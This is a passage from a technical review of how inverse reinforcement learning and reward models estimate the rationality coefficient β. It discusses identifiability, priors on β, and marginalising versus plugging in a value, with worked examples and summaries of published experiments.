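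Demographic characteristics may explain little of how individual annotators differ. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate slope and offset for each of 1,394 PRISM raters, to convert a shared model's rewards into that person's scores from 0 to 100. Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the differences between raters. After correction for the number of tests, only a link between gender and the offset remained, which accounted for 1.8% of the variation. A rater's slope is not the same as β, because it also depends on how the person uses the scoring scale. Still, the result suggests that a σ(x) based on demographics misses most of the differences between annotators.

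Liu, Lu and Sun also used their intervals to compare two older language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. Zephyr's significant wins outnumbered its significant losses by only six. They then tested two rules for choosing among up to 128 generated replies to each prompt. The usual rule picks the reply with the highest estimated reward, while their more cautious rule picks the one with the highest lower confidence limit. When scored by a separate reward model, the cautious rule did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by at most about 3%. Both rules used the same fitted reward, so the experiment tests the usefulness of the intervals but not the benefit of estimating σ(x).

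### Demonstrators who disagree about the reward

In IRLEED, the method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, demonstrators can differ in what they want as well as in how consistently they pursue it. Demonstrator i has a precision βᵢ and a reward error εᵢ, and acts on the weights θ + εᵢ instead of the true weights θ. Let gᵢ be the demonstrator's feature totals minus those that the model predicts. The log-likelihood then has three slopes:

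- for the shared weights θ, the sum of βᵢgᵢ over all demonstrators
- for the reward error εᵢ, βᵢgᵢ
- for the precision βᵢ, (θ + εᵢ)·gᵢ.

The shared weights therefore respond most to demonstrators with a high precision, while each reward error responds only to its own demonstrator.

The likelihood leaves far more undetermined here than when everyone shares one reward. With N demonstrators, the data determine N lists of d scaled weights, uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). The unknowns are N coefficients, N lists of d errors and d shared weights, so N + d numbers remain free. For any θ and any positive coefficients, setting εᵢ = uᵢ/βᵢ − θ gives the same fit. For example, the fit is unchanged if Ana and Ben both have β = 1, the shared reward is zero and all their preferences are recorded as errors.

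Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovering the true weights, because other weights also maximise the likelihood. They add that the likelihood doesn't rule out a shared reward of zero. The neural-network version of IRLEED penalises large errors to discourage that outcome, but this penalty, like one on the weights, doesn't set the scale. Two conventions together would remove the ambiguity. Requiring the errors to average zero would supply d conditions, and giving each demonstrator's perceived reward unit length would supply the other N.

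Their experiments measured how well the learned policies performed. In a small grid world, they simulated five demonstrators for each of 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, collected 40 demonstrations from each demonstrator, and repeated every setting 100 times. On average, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better than those of maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all the demonstrations as coming from one person with β = 1. The advantage grew with the reward errors, especially when precision was high, which suggests that much of the gain came from modelling the errors rather than from estimating β.

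The IRLEED experiments on two Atari games combined demonstrations by a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. They compared IRLEED with two other methods. IQ, which IRLEED extends, estimates neither precision nor reward errors. ILEED, an earlier method, estimates expertise but does not account for how actions change the environment. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Space Invaders, program's data | Space Invaders, both | Qbert, program's data | Qbert, both |
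|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRLEED | 768 | 910 | 8,049 | 9,336 |
| IQ | 754 | 755 | 8,092 | 8,182 |
| ILEED | 783 | 802 | 5,926 | 5,511 |

Averaged over the two games, IRLEED beat IQ by 17% and ILEED by 41% on the combined data. It was also the only method that gained much from the human recordings. On their own, the recordings were nearly useless to all three methods because their colours and frame rate did not match the simulator's. The human players had scored higher than the program, averaging 1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders, so if IRLEED gave them a low β, the reason would have been the mismatch in the recordings and not poor play.

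Better policies do not show that IRLEED recovered β. A policy's performance depends on the shared reward, and the same reward can be paired with many sets of coefficients. Extra parameters for each data source can also improve a policy just by fitting that source's quirks. A direct test would fix the scale by convention and compare the fitted ratios between coefficients with the true ratios. Beliaev and Pedarsani knew the true coefficients in their grid world, but they compared only policies there and, in one setting, showed a picture of the recovered rewards.

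### Coefficients that vary by feature

The same person may attend to one part of a task and neglect another. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright throughout but pay no attention to its distance from a laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu therefore give each feature its own coefficient, so that the probability of a path is proportional to

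exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …),

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the path's feature totals. One set of demonstrations reveals only the d products βⱼθⱼ, which leaves d numbers undetermined. A product close to zero may mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they weren't attending to it.

Their robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations and compares this variation with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not optimise the feature. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account. It assumes that θ is the same in the original and new demonstrations but uses a separate list of coefficients for each set.

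A second set of demonstrations is not enough, because the two sets give 2d products but involve 3d unknowns. Merker, Walker and Bobu solve this by allowing only two values, β_high and β_low. A neglected feature has the low value in the initial demonstrations and the high value in the targeted ones, and the reverse holds for the other features. Suppose θ = (0.6, 0.8), β_high = 2.5 and β_low = 0.25, and the person at first neglects feature 2. The products are (1.5, 0.2) in the initial demonstrations and (0.15, 2) in the targeted ones. For each feature, one product is ten times the other, so β_high is ten times β_low. The products that contain β_high are 1.5 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, so feature 2 matters a third more than feature 1. From the initial demonstrations alone, feature 2 would seem to matter less than a seventh as much as feature 1.

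The data would still leave one overall scale undetermined. Merker, Walker and Bobu choose the two values, and with them the scale, by tuning on simulated feedback rather than estimating them from the person's demonstrations. The method also assumes that people attend to a feature once the robot mentions it. If someone keeps neglecting the feature, the learner will infer that they don't care about it.

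In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, people's demonstrations raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far. On this scale, 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tests the explanations but not whether a robot can detect neglect. It also doesn't test whether the two assumed coefficients resemble those of real people.

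*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot asks the person to focus on the neglected features, and the learner gives those features a fixed coefficient and all others a coefficient of zero. When simulated people had neglected a single feature, the focused questions at first improved the learned reward quickly, but further questions made it worse. The answers contained no information about how to balance the neglected feature against the rest, so its estimated weight kept growing. Because the weight vector can have a length of at most one, the other weights had to shrink. The learner can't correct that balance from the data unless some feature matters in both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

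### Coefficients that vary by situation

People can also be more reliable in some situations than in others. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions this as a weakness of using one β per annotator, since someone may judge certain kinds of prompt well and others badly. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function of the situation. Both the reward and the coefficient are weighted sums of the situation's features φ(s), with weights θ for the reward and v for the coefficient. The probability of a path then depends on

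Σ (v·φ(s))(θ·φ(s)),

where the sum runs over the situations along the path. Exchanging v and θ leaves this sum unchanged, so one person's behaviour cannot show which list describes the reward and which describes the carelessness.

Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a reward but have different lists v. The reward weights are then the factor common to everyone's behaviour. The people have to be careless in different places, because if all their lists v are multiples of one another, the exchange is possible again. The overall scale is still undetermined, as it was for Ana and Ben.

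The features must also be coarser than the situations. If every situation has its own feature, doubling the reward in one situation and halving everyone's coefficient there leaves their predicted choices unchanged, however many people the learner observes. Sharing features between situations prevents this, because changing one weight then affects every situation that shares the feature.

The evidence for this approach is still slight. Lerner generated paths in a grid world from one pair of lists and recovered that pair from a small set of candidates. Swapping the two lists would have predicted the same paths, so the recovery must have depended on which candidates were in the set or on the prior. Lerner also designed, but did not run, tests on recordings of 88 people playing the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

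## Which priors have been placed on the coefficient, and what do they do?

Bayesian IRL usually puts a prior on the reward alone, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues did in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A learner that also estimates the rationality coefficient, β, needs a prior on β too. This prior can't replace an anchor, and for very consistent people it can affect the estimate more than their answers do.

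### Priors without an anchor

Let p(β) and q(θ) be independent priors on the coefficient and the d reward weights, and let f(u) be the likelihood of the answers at the scaled weights u = βθ. The posterior of β and θ is proportional to f(βθ)p(β)q(θ). To rewrite it in terms of β and u, replace θ by u/β. A small region of θ-space becomes β^d times as large in u-space, so the density has to be divided by β^d:

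p(β, u given the answers) ∝ f(u) · p(β) q(u/β) β^(−d).

Once u is fixed, f(u) is a constant, which leaves

p(β given u and the answers) ∝ p(β) q(u/β) β^(−d).

The answers no longer appear on the right-hand side. Further answers make the estimate of u more precise, but even when u is known exactly, the two priors determine how uncertain β remains.

One example is a log-normal prior on both β and the length of θ, under which the logarithm of each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person in the running example has scaled weights of length 2.5. With these priors, the posterior median of their β is 1.58, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 6.3. The standard deviation of log β is 0.710 after 200 answers and would be 0.707 after infinitely many.

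A narrow prior on the length of θ loosely fixes the scale of the reward. If the logarithm of that length has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, unlimited data would determine β to within about 10%, which is the researcher's own uncertainty about the size of the reward.

A prior can also supply a soft anchor that the researcher didn't intend. If every weight is uniform between 0 and 1, then q is constant inside that box, and the posterior of β given u is proportional to p(β)β^(−d) for any β at least as large as the largest scaled weight. Maximum likelihood can't distinguish between these values of β, but the factor β^(−d) favours the smallest. With a largest scaled weight of 1.99 and a flat p(β), the median of β is 3.98 for two weights and 2.00 for a hundred. The largest of a hundred uniform weights is almost certainly close to 1, so with that many weights the prior is nearly equivalent to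 fixing the largest weight at 1.

### The prior implied on the scaled weights

With unit-length weights, β is the length of u, and a prior on β becomes a prior on something the answers can determine. If all directions of θ are equally probable, the probability that |u| lies between r and r + dr is p(r)dr. This probability is spread evenly over a thin shell of radius r, whose volume is proportional to r^(d−1)dr. Dividing the probability by the volume gives the density

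π(u) ∝ p(|u|) · |u|^(1−d).

A flat prior on β is therefore not flat on u, and a flat prior on u corresponds to p(β) ∝ β^(d−1), which strongly favours large β. Even a default prior that looks modest can imply a lot about β. With two features, independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the scaled weights put β between 0.23 and 2.7 with 95% probability. With 4,096 features, the same priors put β between 62.6 and 65.4 with 95% probability, before the person has answered anything.

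Under this formula, an exponential prior on β with two features gives π(u) ∝ exp(−|u|)/|u|, which is infinite at u = 0. A program that looks for the u with the highest posterior density will therefore return zero whatever the answers were. Searching over β and the direction of θ avoids this, because the prior density in those coordinates is exp(−β). The point of highest density depends on the choice of coordinates, but the posterior median of β does not.

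### Sampling the coefficient and the reward together

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on β in Bayesian IRL. They used a Gamma(1,1) distribution, which is an exponential distribution with mean 1, and gave the rewards independent Beta(1,1) priors, which are uniform between 0 and 1. They drew from the joint posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant:

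1. Draw a candidate reward function and a candidate β from their priors.
2. Compute the optimal action values for that reward, and turn them into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the actions the demonstrator took, to get the candidate's likelihood.
4. Divide this by the likelihood of the current pair. Accept the candidate if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
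5. Record the accepted candidate, or record the current pair again, and return to the first step.

The sampler ran for 10,000 rounds, and the first 2,000 were discarded as burn-in because early samples still depend on the starting point. The remaining values of β are draws from its posterior.

The algorithm as printed also divides the likelihood by the prior density. Candidates already come from the prior, so this division would cancel the prior and leave a flat, improper one on β. The paper's general formula for the method gives the likelihood ratio in step 4.

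Drawing candidates from the prior is simple but wasteful. For the 200 answers in the running example, with an exponential prior on β and all directions equally likely, the average candidate's likelihood is only about 0.3% of the maximum. With more weights or more answers, good candidates are even rarer.

The experiments used randomly generated decision problems and mazes, with simulated demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann model. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis measured loss, which is how much lower a policy's value is than the best policy's under the demonstrator's true reward, summed over all situations. Over 100 random environments, the policy learned with this sampler had a lower average loss than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Three earlier methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, did not improve on the demonstrator on average.

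The learned policy can outperform the demonstrator without an accurate β, because it always takes the best action under the estimated reward, whatever that reward's scale, and so avoids the demonstrator's random mistakes. The paper does not compare the sampled coefficients with the true ones. The simulated demonstrators also chose actions the way the learner's model assumed, which helped the learner.

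### Rewards that sum to one

In a second paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) required the rewards of all situations to be non-negative and sum to one, and gave them a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice under that constraint. They say this has the advantage over the earlier uniform priors of clearly separating the reward from the inverse temperature. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, which studies an agent that helps a human partner, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) also used rewards that sum to one, with a uniform prior over them and an exponential prior on β.

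This anchor makes the meaning of β depend on the size of the task. Under the uniform prior, two situations' rewards differ on average by 1 divided by the number of situations. With five situations the difference is 0.2, and a person with β = 8 who chooses between two prizes that far apart takes the better one 83% of the time. With a hundred situations it is 0.01, and the same person takes the better prize 52% of the time. These percentages change in sequential tasks, where action values add up rewards over many steps, but a prior on β that suits a small maze may still imply nearly random behaviour in a large one.

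The second paper is mainly about learning from several tasks at once. Each task has its own reward and its own β, and the prior on the coefficients is hierarchical: they come from a shared Gamma distribution whose two parameters are also unknown. The simplest sampler draws a shared distribution, then a reward and a β for each task, and weights the whole draw by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found this sampler very inefficient with long demonstrations, for the reason given above, and they also used a version of Metropolis–Hastings.

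They tested the hierarchical model on random decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task and demonstrators whose coefficients ranged from 2 to 8. With 20 tasks, it had a lower loss than both the demonstrators and the single-task sampler from the first paper, which assumed one reward for all the demonstrations. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks. Much of the gain may have come from letting the reward differ between tasks, since the true rewards did. This paper also reports loss but not how well the method recovered β.

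### A prior on how good the behaviour is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call a fixed formula such as the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify". They consider it more natural to place a prior on how close the demonstrator's policy is to optimal. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every situation, its expected total reward falls short of the maximum by less than ε. The learner first infers from the demonstrations which policies the person might be following, without using any reward. It then samples some of these policies, computes their shortfall under each candidate reward, and gives more probability to rewards under which the shortfall is small. In a five-situation test problem, this approach made much better use of long demonstrations than sampling β from its prior.

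People may well find it easier to say how much reward a driver's mistakes lose than to choose an inverse temperature. But ε is measured in units of reward, and doubling the reward doubles the shortfall, so this method needs a fixed reward scale just as estimating β does. A reward that is the same everywhere also makes every policy optimal and so passes any threshold, which means the prior on rewards has to keep constant rewards from getting too much weight.

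A researcher can also turn a belief about the shortfall into a prior on β. In the running example, the average shortfall per question is 0.23 at β = 1, 0.10 at β = 2.5 and 0.02 at β = 5. A researcher who believes that the person's average shortfall is between 0.02 and 0.23 would therefore use a prior that puts β between 1 and 5.

### Behaviour near zero and in the tail

Common priors on β differ most near zero and at large values. Near zero, a Gamma density with shape k is proportional to β^(k−1). It is highest at zero when k = 1 and falls to zero there when k is larger. As β approaches zero, a log-normal density falls to zero faster than any power of β. For large β, a Gamma density falls exponentially, while a log-normal density falls more slowly.

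The prior's tail matters when the person makes no mistakes. The table covers the case where someone picked the better option in all 200 questions of the running example and the learner is given the weights, (0.6, 0.8). The second number in each Gamma distribution is its scale parameter.

| Prior on β | 95% range before the answers | Median afterwards | 95% range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1) | 0.03 to 3.7 | 7.6 | 5.5 to 11 |
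| Gamma(4.82, 0.88) | 1.3 to 8.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 to 13 |
| Log-normal, log β with variance 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 10.6 | 6.4 to 28 |
| Uniform from 0 to 50 | 1.3 to 49 | 29 | 9 to 49 |
| Log-normal, log β with variance 10 | 0.002 to 490 | 39 | 8 to 2,700 |

The lower ends of the posterior intervals roughly agree, because any β below about 5 makes 200 correct answers very improbable. The upper ends come from the priors, because the likelihood is almost flat above 15. If a person with β = 10 and a person with β = 100 both give these answers, they get the same posterior under the same prior.

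*Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, a study of a learning task, used the last prior in the table. It placed a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 10, the default of its software, on the logarithm of its choice parameter, and called this prior uninformative. But when two options differ by one unit of reward, the prior gives a 31% probability that the person picks the better one less than 55% of the time and a 37% probability that they pick it more than 95% of the time, leaving only a third for everything in between.

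The prior's shape near zero matters when the person chooses carelessly. If they pick the better option in 50 of the 100 questions of each kind, the likelihood is highest at β = 0. The posterior density then peaks at 0 with the Gamma(1, 1) prior, at 0.17 with the narrower log-normal and at 0.37 with Gamma(4.82, 0.88). If the prior excludes values below 1, the posterior concentrates just above 1.

Such a lower bound can make random answers look like evidence of a preference. In 100 questions, someone who answers at random will sometimes pick the option with more of feature 1 55 times. At β = 0.2, these answers make a weight of 1 on that feature about 7 times as probable as a weight of −1. At β = 1, the ratio is about 22,000. A lower bound above zero is safe only if the researcher already knows that the person was trying. A lower bound of zero rules out no pattern of choices when θ may point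 in any direction, because a negative β has the same effect as reversing θ.

### Priors fitted to people

Psychologists often estimate β in tasks where the experimenter sets the rewards, so the scale is known. In a typical task, people choose repeatedly between two options that give a reward with unknown probabilities. Psychologists model them as updating an estimated value for each option after every outcome and choosing by the Boltzmann formula. Gershman (2016), in *Empirical priors for reinforcement learning models*, proposed taking the maximum-likelihood estimates from one data set and using their distribution as the prior for the next. Kanen, Ersche and colleagues (2019), in *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, give the resulting prior for the inverse temperature as Gamma(4.82, 0.88) and reuse it in a task where a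 win counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

This prior applies only to rewards measured in that way. If a win counted as 100 points, every β would be a hundred times smaller, and the prior's scale would have to shrink from 0.88 to 0.0088. *Sex difference in the weighting of expected uncertainty under chronic stress* (Lei, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2021) used a Gamma(2.8, 0.05) prior for a task in which each option displayed the points it might yield. If 0.05 is a scale, the prior's mean is 0.14, about a thirtieth of the mean of Gershman's, which fits a task where one point is a much smaller reward than a win.

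Copying a Gamma prior carries a further risk, because some programs treat its second number as a scale and others as a rate, which is 1 divided by the scale. MATLAB's standard function takes a scale, while R by default and the statistical program Stan take a rate. *Metacontrol of decision-making strategies in human aging* uses Gamma(3, 0.2), which has a mean of 0.6 if the 0.2 is a scale and 15 if it is a rate. *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* uses Gamma(3, 0.3), which has a mean of 0.9 if the 0.3 is a scale and 10 if it is a rate.

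| Prior | Mean if the second number is a scale | Mean if it is a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma(4.82, 0.88) | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Gamma(3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 10 |
| Gamma(3, 0.2) | 0.6 | 15 |
| Gamma(2.8, 0.05) | 0.14 | 56 |

*A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* avoids the confusion by stating that its Gamma(2, 0.5) priors use a scale.

Even with the right units, a prior fitted to maximum-likelihood estimates carries over their errors. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, refitted data from 166 people who had each made about 100 choices for rewards of 0 or 1. They restricted β to values between 0 and 50. Most estimates were below 10, but a second cluster was at the upper limit. Many of the people in that cluster probably had no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, so a later study that fitted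 its prior to these estimates would build the software's limit into it.

Spektor and Kellen then simulated people with known parameters and tried to recover them. The empirical prior did not systematically improve on maximum likelihood, and it often gave worse results when the simulated population did not match the prior. In a separate test with the simplest model and a full posterior, the 95% interval for β covered 67% of the range from 0 to 50 on average. Doubling the number of choices reduced this to 58%, as did showing the simulated people what the other option would have paid, without adding choices. β was hard to estimate in this test because four fifths of the simulated people had coefficients above 10, where mistakes are rare.

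The prior also depends on the model of learning. Spektor and Kellen started each option's estimated value at 0, and recovery became much worse when the simulated people started at 0.5 instead. In IRL, the Boltzmann formula usually contains the true action values, but in these tasks it contains values that the person is still learning. A researcher who borrows such a prior for IRL has to adjust for this difference as well as for the unit of reward.

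### Hierarchical priors

With a hierarchical prior, researchers estimate the distribution of β from the group being studied instead of borrowing it. Kanen and colleagues used one for 56 people, some with stimulant use disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who were tested on different drugs. Each combination of group and drug has its own average, and individuals vary around it. In most of their models, β is fixed at 1 and the learned values are multiplied by a parameter called reinforcement sensitivity, which has the same effect on choices as β and the same Gamma prior.

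The group distribution pulls each person's estimate towards the group mean, and the pull is strongest for the least precise estimates. If the true values have a standard deviation of τ across people and a person's estimate has a standard error of σ, then under normal distributions the person's own data get a weight of

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 1, this weight is 0.8 for a standard error of 0.5 and 0.2 for a standard error of 2.

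Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, simulated a population in which half the people were measured with a smaller error and half with a larger one. They measured each person twice, keeping the person's true value the same. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 with maximum likelihood and 0.66 with a prior learned from the group. It was higher with the prior because the imprecise estimates moved towards the mean and so had less influence on the correlation, not because anyone's answers had become more informative. When everyone's estimates are equally precise, the prior leaves the correlation unchanged.

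Estimates of β are often least precise for the most consistent people. A hierarchical prior will make these people look more alike than they are, so it is safer for describing a group than for ranking its most consistent members. The prior also doesn't fix the scale of the reward, because the group distribution of β can shift to match any rescaling.

### Checking a prior by simulation

Few people have intuitions about β itself, but many have some about how often a person makes mistakes. A researcher can use these to check a prior before collecting any answers:

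1. Write down the questions or situations the person will face, with the features in their final units and the anchor in place.
2. Draw a β and a set of reward weights from their priors, and simulate the person's choices.
3. Repeat this a thousand times, recording how often the better option wins, how many data sets contain no mistakes, and how often the person would give the same answer if asked twice.
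4. Change the prior if many of the simulated people behave in ways that real people would not.
5. Fit the model to some of the simulated data sets, and compare the estimates of β with the values that produced them.
6. After collecting real answers, fit them again with a second reasonable prior, and report both results if β moves appreciably.

The repeated question is particularly useful because it can be checked against real people's answers even when nobody knows their reward. A person who picks the better option 88% of the time gives the same answer twice 79% of the time, if the two answers are independent.

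A researcher can also derive a prior from a belief about how often the person makes mistakes. For example, they might be 90% sure that the person picks the better of two options, one unit of reward apart, between 75% and 95% of the time. Those frequencies correspond to β values of 1.10 and 2.94, and a log-normal prior with a median of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.30 for log β puts 90% of its probability between them. For a group whose members vary widely in how carefully they choose, a range from 55% to 99% gives a median of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.95 for log β.

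## Is it better to average over the coefficient or to plug in one value?

A learner is usually after the reward and needs the rationality coefficient, β, only to interpret the choices. Let L(R, β) be the likelihood of the observed choices under a reward function R and a coefficient β, with an anchor in place. There are four common ways to turn this into a single score for R:

- Fix β: use L(R, β₀), where the designer picks β₀ in advance.
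- Plug in an estimate: use L(R, β̂), where β̂ comes from data and the learner then treats it as known.
- Profile likelihood: use the largest value that L(R, β) reaches for any β, so that each reward is judged at the β that suits it best.
- Marginalise: use ∫ L(R, β) p(β) dβ, the average of the likelihood over a prior p(β).

Jeon and colleagues fix β in their Bayesian update, and Ghosal and colleagues plug in an estimate from a calibration task.

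### One example, four answers

Suppose only two reward functions are possible. Under reward 1, option A is worth one unit more than option B, and under reward 2 it is the other way round. A person faces this choice four times and picks A three times and B once. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−β)) is the probability of picking the better option, the likelihood is p³(1 − p) under reward 1 and p(1 − p)³ under reward 2. Their ratio is

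(p/(1 − p))² = e^(2β).

If the two rewards were equally plausible beforehand, this ratio gives the odds in favour of reward 1 at any single β.

| Procedure | Likelihood under reward 1 | Likelihood under reward 2 | Odds for reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix β at 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0000003 | 22,000 to 1 |
| Plug in 1.10, the estimate under reward 1 | 0.105 | 0.012 | 9 to 1 |
| Profile likelihood, with β at least 0 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 1.7 to 1 |
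| Average over β = 0.5 and β = 5, equally weighted | 0.049 | 0.017 | 2.9 to 1 |

The same four choices therefore leave reward 1 either practically certain or only somewhat more likely than reward 2.

With β fixed at 5, the model expects about one mistake in 150 choices. The person made one mistake in four choices if reward 1 is correct, and three if reward 2 is. Each extra mistake divides the likelihood by e⁵, or about 148, so the likelihood is about 22,000 times higher under reward 1. The model fits badly under both rewards, but this ratio only compares one with the other. A high fixed β is also risky because the person may make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward then falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

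The plug-in value is ln 3, or about 1.10, because three of the four choices agree with reward 1. The learner then evaluates reward 2 at a β fitted to reward 1. If it had fitted β to reward 2 instead, the best value would have been 0 and the odds would have been even. The odds would also be even if it chose the β that makes the choices most probable on average across the two rewards, because that β is 0 as well. Estimating β from a calibration task with a known reward avoids this problem because the estimate then favours neither candidate.

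Profile likelihood sets β to 1.10 for reward 1 and to 0 for reward 2. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the comparison is between reward 1 and no preference. If β could be negative, reward 2 would fit as well as reward 1, with β = −1.10, and the odds would be even. Profile likelihood also gives the same score to a reward that explains the choices at only one value of β and a reward that explains them equally well over a wide range.

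Marginalising takes that range into account. At β = 0.5 the choices have a probability of 0.091 under reward 1 and 0.033 under reward 2, while at β = 5 both probabilities are much lower. So nearly all of both averages comes from β = 0.5, where the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of reward 1. Including β = 5 raises the odds only to 2.9 to 1, even though it had half the prior probability, because someone with β = 5 would hardly ever make such mixed choices.

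The result still depends on the prior. An exponential prior with mean 1 gives odds of 3.1 to 1, and a uniform prior from 0 to 50 gives 7 to 1. The uniform prior puts more weight on large coefficients, which make reward 2 especially improbable.

### Averaging once or at every decision

A learner that marginalises can put the average in two places. If cᵢ is the person's choice in decision i, it can average once for the whole data set,

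∫ [∏ᵢ P(cᵢ given R, β)] p(β) dβ,

or separately at every decision,

∏ᵢ [∫ P(cᵢ given R, β) p(β) dβ].

The formulas look similar but make different assumptions about the person. The whole-data average assumes the person has one fixed, unknown β. The per-decision average assumes they draw a new β before every choice, so a mistake in one decision gives no information about how consistent they will be in the next.

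In the example, the better option has a probability of 0.62 at β = 0.5 and 0.993 at β = 5. The average is 0.81, which corresponds to odds of 4.2 to 1 in each decision. After one choice on each side cancels out, two choices favouring reward 1 remain. Averaging at each decision therefore squares these odds to give 17.7 to 1, while averaging over the whole data set gives 2.9 to 1. Averaging at each decision has the same effect here as fixing β at 1.44. That equivalent value depends on the gap between the options (it is 0.93 when they differ by two units) but not on the person's recorded choices.

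Suppose the same person first answers 20 questions in which the better option is known to be one unit ahead.

| Record on the 20 known questions | Odds for reward 1, averaging once | Odds, averaging at every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 correct | 2.7 to 1 | 17.7 to 1 |
| 20 correct | about 2,000 to 1 | 17.7 to 1 |

A person with 12 correct answers almost certainly has β = 0.5, so their later choices are weak evidence about their reward. After 20 correct answers, β = 5 is far more probable, and picking A three times out of four is strong evidence for reward 1. The per-decision average can't use this information, because it gives the known questions the same probability under both rewards, so they cancel out of the odds.

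Averaging at every decision would be right if how carefully a person chooses varied independently from one moment to the next. The learner should average once per day if it varies from day to day, and once per person if the data come from several people with different coefficients.

### Altruism and the misplaced average

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, average over β at every decision, although they assume that all agents share one value of it. They study agents who may care about each other. An agent's total reward is its own intrinsic reward plus its altruism level, λ, times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. A selfish agent has λ = 0, an agent with λ = 1 gives the others' average the same weight as its own reward, and an agent with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

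They prove that, when β is known, observing every agent in two sufficiently different groups determines the altruism level λ exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. If β is unknown, the scale of the intrinsic rewards can't be determined, just as it can't for a single person. This doesn't affect λ, because doubling everyone's intrinsic reward leaves it unchanged.

One of their two methods, the "direct reward posterior", assumes that every agent chooses by the Boltzmann model while taking into account that the others do the same. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. The likelihood of a recorded game is

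∏ₜ ∫ P(aₜ in sₜ given R, β) p(β) dβ,

where aₜ lists the actions of all agents at step t, sₜ is the situation, and the integral runs from a lower bound β_min to infinity. Since the integral is inside the product, agents who act at the same moment share a β, but the next step gets a new one. The recorded games lasted 1,000 steps, so even one game would have contained plenty of evidence about a shared β. Putting the integral outside the products over steps, games and groups would have used it.

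The lower bound has to be positive, but the paper doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that the agents' values include an entropy bonus with weight 1/β, which is undefined at β = 0.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), an earlier version of the paper that includes appendices, also gives the sampling algorithm, which computes a different quantity. At every step it draws a β from the prior for each group, solves for the equilibrium at that β, and moves the rewards in the direction that makes the group's recorded games more probable. It also adds random noise to produce a range of plausible rewards instead of a single best one. Over many small steps, this averages the logarithm of the likelihood over the prior, whereas marginalising averages the likelihood itself. In the four-choice example, averaging the logarithms gives odds of e^5.5, or about 245 to 1, because β = 5 counts as much as β =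 0.5 however badly it predicts the choices. To marginalise correctly, the algorithm would have to draw β from its posterior given the current rewards, for instance by updating β along with them.

The other method builds on Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's idea of putting a prior on how good the behaviour is. It first infers which policies each group might be following, then searches for rewards under which those policies are nearly in equilibrium. It averages over β for a group's whole policy, so the steps within a group do share a coefficient.

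The main test used random three-player games with 512 situations. The learner received 200 recorded games played by the four possible groups of three from four agents. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the direct method's error in the altruism levels was 0.040, and the best version of the policy-based method had an error of 0.024. When all the games came from a single group, the direct method's error rose to 0.059 and the policy-based method's to 0.352. Two existing methods, which used one group but were told the true β, had errors of 0.86 and 3.3.

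In smaller games with four players, the direct method became less accurate as the number of recorded games grew. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that this happens because equilibria are harder to fit to larger data sets. Repeatedly drawing β from the prior may also contribute, because the algorithm keeps using values that a large data set would have ruled out.

The prior on β was exponential with a parameter of 10. If that is a rate, the prior mean is 0.1, the same value that generated the behaviour in the random games. The estimates of the intrinsic rewards remained accurate under a uniform prior. None of the experiments compares averaging over β with plugging in an estimate, so the low errors don't show that averaging helped.

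### Preferences and precision in language models

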